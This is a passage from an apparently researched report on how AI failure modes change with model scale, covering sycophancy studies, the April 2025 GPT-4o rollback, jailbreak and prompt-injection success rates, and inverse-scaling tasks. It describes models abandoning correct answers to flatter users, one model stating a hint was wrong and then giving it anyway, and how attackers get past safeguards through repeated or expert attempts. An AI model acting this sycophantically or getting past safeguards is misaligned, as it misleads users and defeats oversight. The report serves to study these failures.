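The overall gaps are modest, and they are often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it. Still, modest gaps don't rule out the mechanism in the theorem. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and strong optimization can amplify a preference of that size. Raters who rightly reward agreement with valid claims may also teach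 a reward model that agreement is good in general.

Two other recent papers disagree about when in training models become sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu). It arose mainly during the initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

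*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, found that sycophancy grew with the number of preference comparisons used in training. Matching the full dataset's effect took at least 75,000 comparisons, so developers could discard over 70% of the data at random without reducing sycophancy. If the cause is spread across that many comparisons, developers can't remove it by finding and deleting a few bad examples.

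The two findings may be compatible. Preference training multiplies a model's existing odds of agreeing with the user, so most of its sycophancy can predate that training even if the training makes it worse.

### Do larger models give in more?

The idea that sycophancy increases with model size goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). They gave models a description of a user, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models more often gave the answer that fitted the user's apparent views. Wei and colleagues later found that both scaling and instruction tuning increased sycophancy. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues' finding about models with only initial training did not replicate on OpenAI's models of that kind.

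Many of those early questions had no settled answer, so a model could match the user's opinion without stating anything false. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) instead used about 42,000 factual questions with short, definite answers. The researchers put each question to 14 models with downloadable weights, from 1 billion parameters upward, first alone and then with a right or wrong opinion from the user. They worded the opinions in 21 ways, varying, for example, how sure the user was and where the claim came from.

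On average, a user's wrong opinion overturned 19.5% of the answers that the models had got right on their own. This rate fell with model size, mostly between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and then leveled off. Yet every model was most accurate when the user was right and least accurate when the user was wrong. In most model families, larger models were also more likely to accept a right suggestion after a wrong first answer, so their resistance to wrong suggestions isn't just a tendency to keep their first answer.

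When given a wrong opinion, the models abandoned 44% of their correct answers to the hardest questions and 12% of those to the easiest. Larger models get more hard questions right, so hard questions make up a larger share of their correct answers. The true effect of size may therefore be somewhat stronger than the measured one. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models respond less to pressure or start with a stronger preference for the correct answer.

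Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", average accuracy dropped by 29 points to 28%. This wording partly changes the question, since a model could reasonably read it as asking what the group believes. Claims of expertise and warnings not to disappoint the user made little difference.

Size is an even worse predictor of how models respond in personal matters. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and statements based on unsupported assumptions. It presented each situation in eight ways, for example with a plea for reassurance or a request for an independent judgment, and measured how often the model's verdict changed. The largest model was the most stable on average, but models of 7 billion to 14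 billion parameters varied widely. In one set of tests, asking for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, and asking for an independent view lowered it by 20.

Stability alone isn't evidence of good judgment, because a model that always sides with the user would get a perfect score for stability. The study included only one 70-billion-parameter model, so that model's result could also reflect how its developer trained it, not only its size.

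Different tests may also measure different failure modes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers looked much alike, and a classifier given only the text identified the right mode just 58% of the time. Inside the model, though, the modes were easy to tell apart and relied on different circuits. If scale also affects them differently, a single sycophancy score will depend on which of them a test triggers. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect of scale depends on the setting.

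### Two studies of models that read images

Two studies of vision-language models, which take images and text, seem to contradict each other. In *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), sycophancy increased with size in most model families. The models answered multiple-choice questions about objects in photographs, but every option was flawed. If a model chose one anyway, the researchers repeated the question and asked whether it contained a mistake, then repeated this step with an instruction not to be sycophantic.

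They counted a model as sycophantic if it acknowledged the mistake only after that instruction, or if it acknowledged the mistake both times but had still chosen a flawed option. If it never acknowledged a mistake, they called the failure authority bias, meaning too much trust in the question. The table gives the share of cases in each group for the smallest and largest models of three families.

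| Model | Authority bias | Sycophantic | Inconsistent | Avoided the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2, 2 billion | 82% | 6% | 0% | 11% |
| Ovis2, 34 billion | 16% | 75% | 0% | 8% |
| InternVL2.5-InternLM, 2 billion | 52% | 17% | 18% | 13% |
| InternVL2.5-InternLM, 26 billion | 29% | 58% | 8% | 5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama, 8 billion | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama, 110 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

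Both Ovis2 models fell into the trap about 90% of the time. The larger one was much more likely to acknowledge the mistake, so most of its failures counted as sycophancy instead of authority bias, but they were no less frequent. These failures may not really be sycophancy, because the question gave no way to reject all the options. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 120 students, about 31% of responses also combined a flawed choice with an acknowledgment of the mistake.

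*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) found the opposite trend. Six models rated how well 173,810 computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions of fantasy characters. A rating counted as sycophantic if it was at least 70 out of 100 but the model's explanation mentioned few of the details in the description. The smallest model, with 450 million parameters, gave sycophantic ratings in 22.3% of cases, and one with 7 billion did so in 6.0%.

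The correlation with size was very strong (r = −0.96), but it is based on six models from six different makers. The two 7-billion-parameter models had rates of 6.0% and 10.5%, so size was not the only influence. The test measured unjustified generosity and involved no user with an opinion, while Liu and colleagues measured how models handled a flawed question, so the two trends don't really conflict.

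### When following a wrong hint takes skill

A more capable model might be sycophantic where a weaker one can't be. Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, tested this with arithmetic word problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated and to be pretty sure of. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-3.5 gave the user's answer 0 times and GPT-5.1 gave it 8 times. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

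GPT-3.5 solved only 43 of the problems, against 76 for GPT-5.1, so it was not more reliable overall. Chang argues that to follow a wrong hint, a model must find a plausible way to get from the problem to the hinted answer, and that GPT-3.5 could not do this on hard problems. On 500 easier ones, it followed the hint 24% to 32% of the time. Those figures come from tests in which a second model, acting as a judge, could reject an answer and ask for another. The table compares the models in these tests, with ranges for different judges.

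| Model with a judge | Followed the hint on easier problems | Followed the hint on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24–32% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2–1.2% | 0–1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.2–0.4% | 3–4% |

Harder problems made GPT-3.5 less likely to follow the hint and GPT-5.1 more likely to follow it. The newer models did far better on the easier problems. Without a judge, GPT-3.5 followed the hint on 68% of the easier problems, GPT-4o on 44% and GPT-5.1 on 11%, but GPT-5.1's prompt included an instruction to trust its own checked result over the hint.

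The proposed explanation fits the totals better than it fits the individual failures. In the eight cases on hard problems, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted answer anyway. It gave no plausible justification for the hint, so these failures must have some other cause.

One table lists GPT-3.5 with a judge as following no hints on the easier problems, which conflicts with the 24% to 32% elsewhere in the same table. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, reports the same arithmetic results. They appear to come from the same experiment, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence, based on a single run of each test. The three models also belong to different generations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It does suggest that a failure can be absent from a weak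 model only because the task is too hard for it.

Chang also reports that a judge eliminated sycophancy in GPT-5.1, lowering the rate on the easier problems from 11.4% to zero. But the paper's table of judge pairings puts that rate at 0.2% to 0.4%, and 3% to 4% remained on hard problems. The paper says the judge worked without the right answers, although the published prompts include them. A user who needs help with a problem doesn't have those answers, so even a true zero in this test wouldn't show that the failure was gone in practice.

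### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product came from an update to an existing model, GPT-4o. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's account, as summarized by Huang and colleagues, the updated model could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

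OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the theorem, in which a model becomes more sycophantic when its reward favors agreement more strongly.

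OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, but none of its release checks tested for it. Its other automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. User approval was a poor safeguard because it was also part of what the training had rewarded. In a reliability growth model, such an update would count as a fix with negative effectiveness for sycophancy.

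### Separating size from targeted training

After the rollback, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), which describes the model's safety tests. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning. In early measurements of actual use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

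These reductions of 64% to 75% are close to the 70% that an average fix achieves in weapons programs. Other changes in the new generation, including any in size, could explain some of the improvement. If any of them made GPT-5 more sycophantic, the targeted training may have achieved more than these figures show.

Comparisons between commercial models have the same weakness. In the second of Chang's papers, five models judged whether pieces of causal reasoning were valid, and the user then challenged their answers. GPT-3.5 abandoned 21% of its correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo 38% and GPT-5.2 13%, so there was no steady trend across the OpenAI generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku each abandoned about 75%.

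Experiments on a single model avoid this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge whose grading rules emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than after training that played down those values, with no change in model size. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. Targeted training can also reduce sycophancy, as Wei and colleagues showed by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic examples.

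Even with fixed weights, a model's sycophancy depends on the information it is given about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding memory to a chatbot therefore changes the inputs its model receives, and the sycophancy rate from earlier tests may no longer apply.

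## Jailbreak susceptibility as models grow

Unlike most hallucinations, jailbreaks are failures that someone causes deliberately, and that person can keep trying until an attempt works. The success rate of jailbreaks therefore depends on the attacker's skill, patience and money as well as on the model. Larger models resist some attacks better than small ones, but the biggest recent gains in resistance have come from safeguards that developers built specifically to stop misuse.

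### How success grows with repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

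If a developer makes each jailbreak attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker can cancel the improvement by making ten times as many attempts. An attacker can automate the process and make thousands of attempts.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest that the security company ran in November 2026, in which people tried to break AI models' safeguards. Of the 24 models ranked, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 6 attempts on the weaker model and 231 on the stronger one. A determined attacker might try 231 times, though few casual users would.

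Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts at prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The third column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. The last column shows the expected rates if attacks never succeed in 37% of the test cases and each attempt in the others has a 7.5% chance of success.

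| Attempts | Reported success | If all cases are alike | If 37% never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Many other mixtures of easy and hard cases would also fit these three numbers, and attacks might still succeed on the hard cases after 10,000 attempts. But whenever some cases are easier than others, the chance of success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the average success rate would suggest.

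Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. The 4,508 people in Gray Swan's contest sent 5.7 million messages, or about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 26% of the people succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If everyone had sent 1,260 messages with the same chance of success, practically all of them would have broken a model at least once. Many of those who never did may have sent only a few messages, but skill probably also mattered.

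The chance of success can change between attempts as well. An attacker may learn from each refusal, which raises the chance next time. The same model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days, as SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, notes in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much an attack's reported success rate depends on the test procedure. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. When the researchers sent the same requests repeatedly, a check that looked only for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, while a language model grader put it at 50% and an informal manual review at 42%. It remains unclear whether repetition gets past a model's refusals or partly produces incoherent answers that the grader accepts. An attack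 success rate means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they made and how they judged success.

### The effect of size on a model ladder

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) is the main controlled study of model size and resistance to attack. It covers ten models from the Pythia family, ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, which their developers trained in a consistent way on the same public data. It also covers Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

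Most of these models were classifiers, which sort text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. An automated attack altered each text to make the model misclassify it. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that mistakes it already made would not count as successful attacks.

In the Pythia family, the effect of size depended on the task:

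| Task | Effect of size on attack success |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | Fell from almost 100% in the smallest model to under 20% in the largest |
| Recognizing spam | Rose over a more than fiftyfold increase in size, from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Judging which of two words is longer | No clear improvement |

On film reviews, successful attacks fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in model size. On word length, the scaling exponent was about zero, meaning that size made almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not predict such differences, since the smallest spam classifier was already right 98% of the time and the largest 99%.

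The Qwen2.5 classifiers also gave mixed results. Larger size seemed to help on film reviews and a harmful-content task, but not on spam. In the study's only test of chatbots, Qwen2.5 models that had refused harmful requests resisted attacks better at every step up in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chatbots had received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

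They tested that idea on the classifiers with adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and then trains it on the attacks. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given rate, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it.

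After training against one attack, larger models carried over more of their resistance to a slightly different attack than small ones did. No model of any size reliably carried over its resistance to an attack that differed more. Howe and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Anil and colleagues that one type of attack often works better on larger models, which would make it a failure mode with a negative scaling exponent.

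### Attackers' compute against defenders' compute

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. For the spam task, they worked out how much compute an attacker would need to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the results lie near straight lines, which correspond to

A = c × D^s,

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's, and c and s depend on the model. In every model the slope s was below 1. This means that when the defender doubles its spending, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender would have to spend a hundred times as much to make an attack ten times as expensive.

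The lines also shifted in the defender's favor as models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. But this extrapolates from small classifiers and one method of defense, and the attacker was ahead at every size the study covered.

The calculation also counts the attacker's effort separately for each text, because the researchers designed a new attack for each one, but a reusable jailbreak has to be found only once.

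*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested how well language models could attack one another in more than 500 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded less often when the target was more capable than the attacker. A larger model may therefore be safer from today's automated attackers but lose that protection once attackers have equally capable models.

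### Expert time to break commercial models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government testing of more than 30 leading AI systems. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

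But the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked the first model's answers about biological misuse. The same kind of test on the second model took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

Time to the first jailbreak resembles time to first failure in a weapons test. In Crow's model, the failure rate is the same just after the first failure as just before it, but after the first universal jailbreak, the attacker can expect most further requests to succeed. Seven hours of work spread over 1,000 harmful requests comes to about 25 seconds per request.

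The comparison covers two models and one type of misuse, biological, which companies defend against more heavily than almost any other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't patch copies that have been downloaded.

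Davies called expert time a rough measure. The experts get better at finding jailbreaks as defenses improve, so a fixed team with fixed methods might have needed even longer to jailbreak the newer model.

### Capability explains little of the difference

The UK AI Security Institute found a weak positive relationship between models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. Differences in GPQA scores statistically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). If scale alone made models resistant, more capable models should be much harder to break.

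Davies concluded that the improvement has come mainly from effort and investment, such as additional safety training and separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. The correlation alone doesn't prove this. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and the other nine tenths could include chance and differences between companies unrelated to safeguards. Unlike a model ladder, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size.

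Comparing jailbreak times within a single model gives better evidence. When biological requests take 30 times as long to unlock as other harmful requests, size can't explain the gap, because the same model answers both. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since a developer can block requests about dangerous biology without losing many useful answers. But the developer still had to build the safeguards that block them.

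Greater capability can even create a weakness if safeguards don't keep up. The institute points out that a model may understand a harmful exchange that a less capable monitoring model can't.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models. The group assembled 1,500 attacks by combining methods, most of them publicly known. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an expert chose the other 500. Each attack covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of these subjects.

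To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if fewer than half succeeded. They put the remaining attacks through a second test with 24 requests before running the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
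| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Success again depended heavily on the attacker, even against the same model. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's own summary, reports that jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were cheapest to find for cyberattacks, at an average of $24 each. These averages divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found, so many near copies would make them look low. Timm and colleagues also calculated a cost that accounts for near copies and for the expense of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. By that measure, finding one for a given subject would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro,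 apart from biology. The ranking stays the same, but jailbreaking Gemini no longer costs less than $300. All the costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

In biology, the estimated cost was above $14,200 for all four models. Data in an appendix suggest that this is because some companies' systems block a request before the model starts to answer. The researchers recorded how often this happened to harmful requests with no jailbreak, and the table averages the figures for the study's two sets of requests.

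| Model | Biology requests blocked | Cost to break in biology | Cyber requests blocked | Cost to break in cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | over $14,200 | 0% | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | over $14,200 | 0% | $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | over $14,200 | 88% | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | over $14,200 | 100% | over $14,200 |

On biology and cyberattacks, every model was hard to break where its operator blocked most plain requests and easy to break where the operator blocked none. Model size can't explain the difference between the two subjects for Grok and Gemini, because each model was the same size in both. But blocking doesn't explain every result either. GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to break on chemistry, where its operator blocked only about 1% of plain requests in advance, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

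A new generation can also improve on one subject without improving on the others. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, at least as many worked on the newer model as on the older one.

### What it means that a model held

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a subject would not have counted as universal. The result also covers only the attacks in the set, and the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

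$14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by the same kind of search, if one exists. It comes from a standard bound for tests in which no attack succeeds. The limit rises in proportion to the number of attacks tried, so twice as many unsuccessful attacks would have roughly doubled it without the model being any safer. A cleverer attacker could spend much less.

A model that held could still give harmful answers. The researchers gave each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each with no jailbreak, and counted a request if at least one answer was harmful. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. The single cases might be grading errors, since the automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers in a check against human judgments. But it also missed 24% of successful jailbreaks,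 so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reported that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The leaderboard result was still correct for the attacks FAR.AI had tried.

### Results from late 2026

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the office got past each one's safeguards in under 12 hours. Because that figure is an upper limit, it doesn't show which was hardest to break.

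Gray Swan has also tested newer models for help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports the chance of a break within one attempt.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would break GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards about a quarter of the time. The real rate could be lower, for the same reason as with Claude Opus 4.5, or higher if the attacker adapts. These rates don't contradict the zeros on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because a break here is a different event from a universal jailbreak.

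The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser failed in all 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The absence of successful attacks in the browser test therefore applies to one setting and one set of attacks.

A simple count of jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that reveals a minor fact as to one that unlocks a whole subject. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. With these grades, a developer could report that its remaining jailbreaks had become less serious even if their number had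 not fallen.

A known jailbreak can keep working from one model generation to the next if nobody fixes it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depending on the subject. A jailbreak published for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged.

Safeguards can also get worse in a new version and recover without any change in scale. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes October and November tests of several versions of one model with different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The new version without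 classifiers refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed the weakness in the underlying model.

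## Failure classes that have been removed and failure classes that have appeared

Developers have removed some kinds of failure from AI systems completely. In the clearest cases, they did this by adding ordinary software around the model, which works for a model of any size. Scale has made some other failures so rare that tests hardly detect them. But more capable models have begun to fail in ways that weaker ones couldn't.

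### Failures that added software makes impossible

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a grammar, and a program gives zero probability to every token that would break it. Even a small or badly trained model filling in an electronic form then can't leave out a bracket or put a word in a number field.

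*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects 28 published results on fixes that each target one kind of failure. Seven of the fixes, including constrained decoders, syntax checks and proof checkers, eliminate that failure by construction. In the weapons models' terms, these seven have a fix effectiveness factor (FEF) of exactly 1, but only for the property that the software enforces.

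| Added software | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoder | Output that breaks the grammar | A correctly formatted form with a false date, or one cut off at the length limit |
| Calculator | Slips in the sums it performs | The right answer to the wrong sum |
| Syntax check | Programs that break the rules of the language | A program that runs but does the wrong thing |
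| Proof checker | Invalid proofs | A valid proof of something other than what the user meant, or no proof at all |

The guarantees also hold only if the added software has no bugs and the model's output always passes through it. For example, a calculator can't prevent errors in arithmetic that the model does without it.

Removing arithmetic errors can still leave many failures. In a method called PAL, the model writes a short program for each problem and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, PAL raised accuracy from 20.1% to 61.5%, which cut the failure rate by about half. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the problem, which an interpreter can't correct.

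Zero failures on a benchmark is weaker evidence that a kind of failure has been removed. Arbuzov and colleagues report that a system called Acurai eliminated hallucinations on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents. They treat this as a result for one benchmark, because nothing in the system makes a false statement impossible.

None of these fixes depends on scale. OpenAI has reported that mismatched parentheses disappear as models grow, but a constrained decoder can rule them out even in a tiny model.

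### Tasks on which larger models first got worse

The best records of failures that faded with scale come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

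In one task, Memo Trap, the model has to end the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models more often wrote "fonder", apparently because they had memorized the original better.

The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. The table gives accuracy on six of the tasks.

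| Task | What the model has to do | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a sum without copying the last example's answer | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid argument | 100% | 0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Memo Trap | End a well-known phrase differently | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
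| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Training compute increased about 10,000-fold from the smallest PaLM model to the largest, while the failure rate on the Hindsight Neglect task rose from 53% to 80% and then fell to 12%. Extrapolating from the two smallest models would have wrongly predicted that the failure rate would keep rising.

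Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is checking whether the bet paid off. In this explanation, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor and get the answer wrong, while the largest can do the real task. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they caution that a recovery doesn't mean a task is solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

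The smallest model's perfect score on Modus Tollens doesn't show that it could reason. In this task, the model is given arguments such as "If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet" and must judge whether the conclusion is correct. The right answer is always "Yes", so a model that outputs "Yes" every time scores 100%.

Changing the prompt could help more than increasing the model's size. When the prompt included one worked example with its reasoning written out, all four PaLM models scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. When the prompt included the same example without the reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored zero.

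### Whether newer models still fail these tasks

McKenzie and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but did worse than chance, and worse than every GPT-3 model, on Memo Trap. Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of McKenzie and colleagues' tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate on Memo Trap when it used extended reasoning.

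Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026, so it is unknown which of these failures remain in current systems. A model that scores above 98% could still get up to 24 of the 1,236 original Modus Tollens questions wrong. The improvement since PaLM can't be credited to scale alone, partly because newer models may have seen the published tasks during training.

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five benchmarks, on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more. The smaller models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the larger ones 41.5%. Because the researchers chose these problems because they showed this gap, chance probably accounts for some of it.

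### Removing the training data

Developers can also try to remove an unwanted ability by leaving out the material the model would learn it from. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company took cyber-related data out of the training text and the reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills.

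*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |
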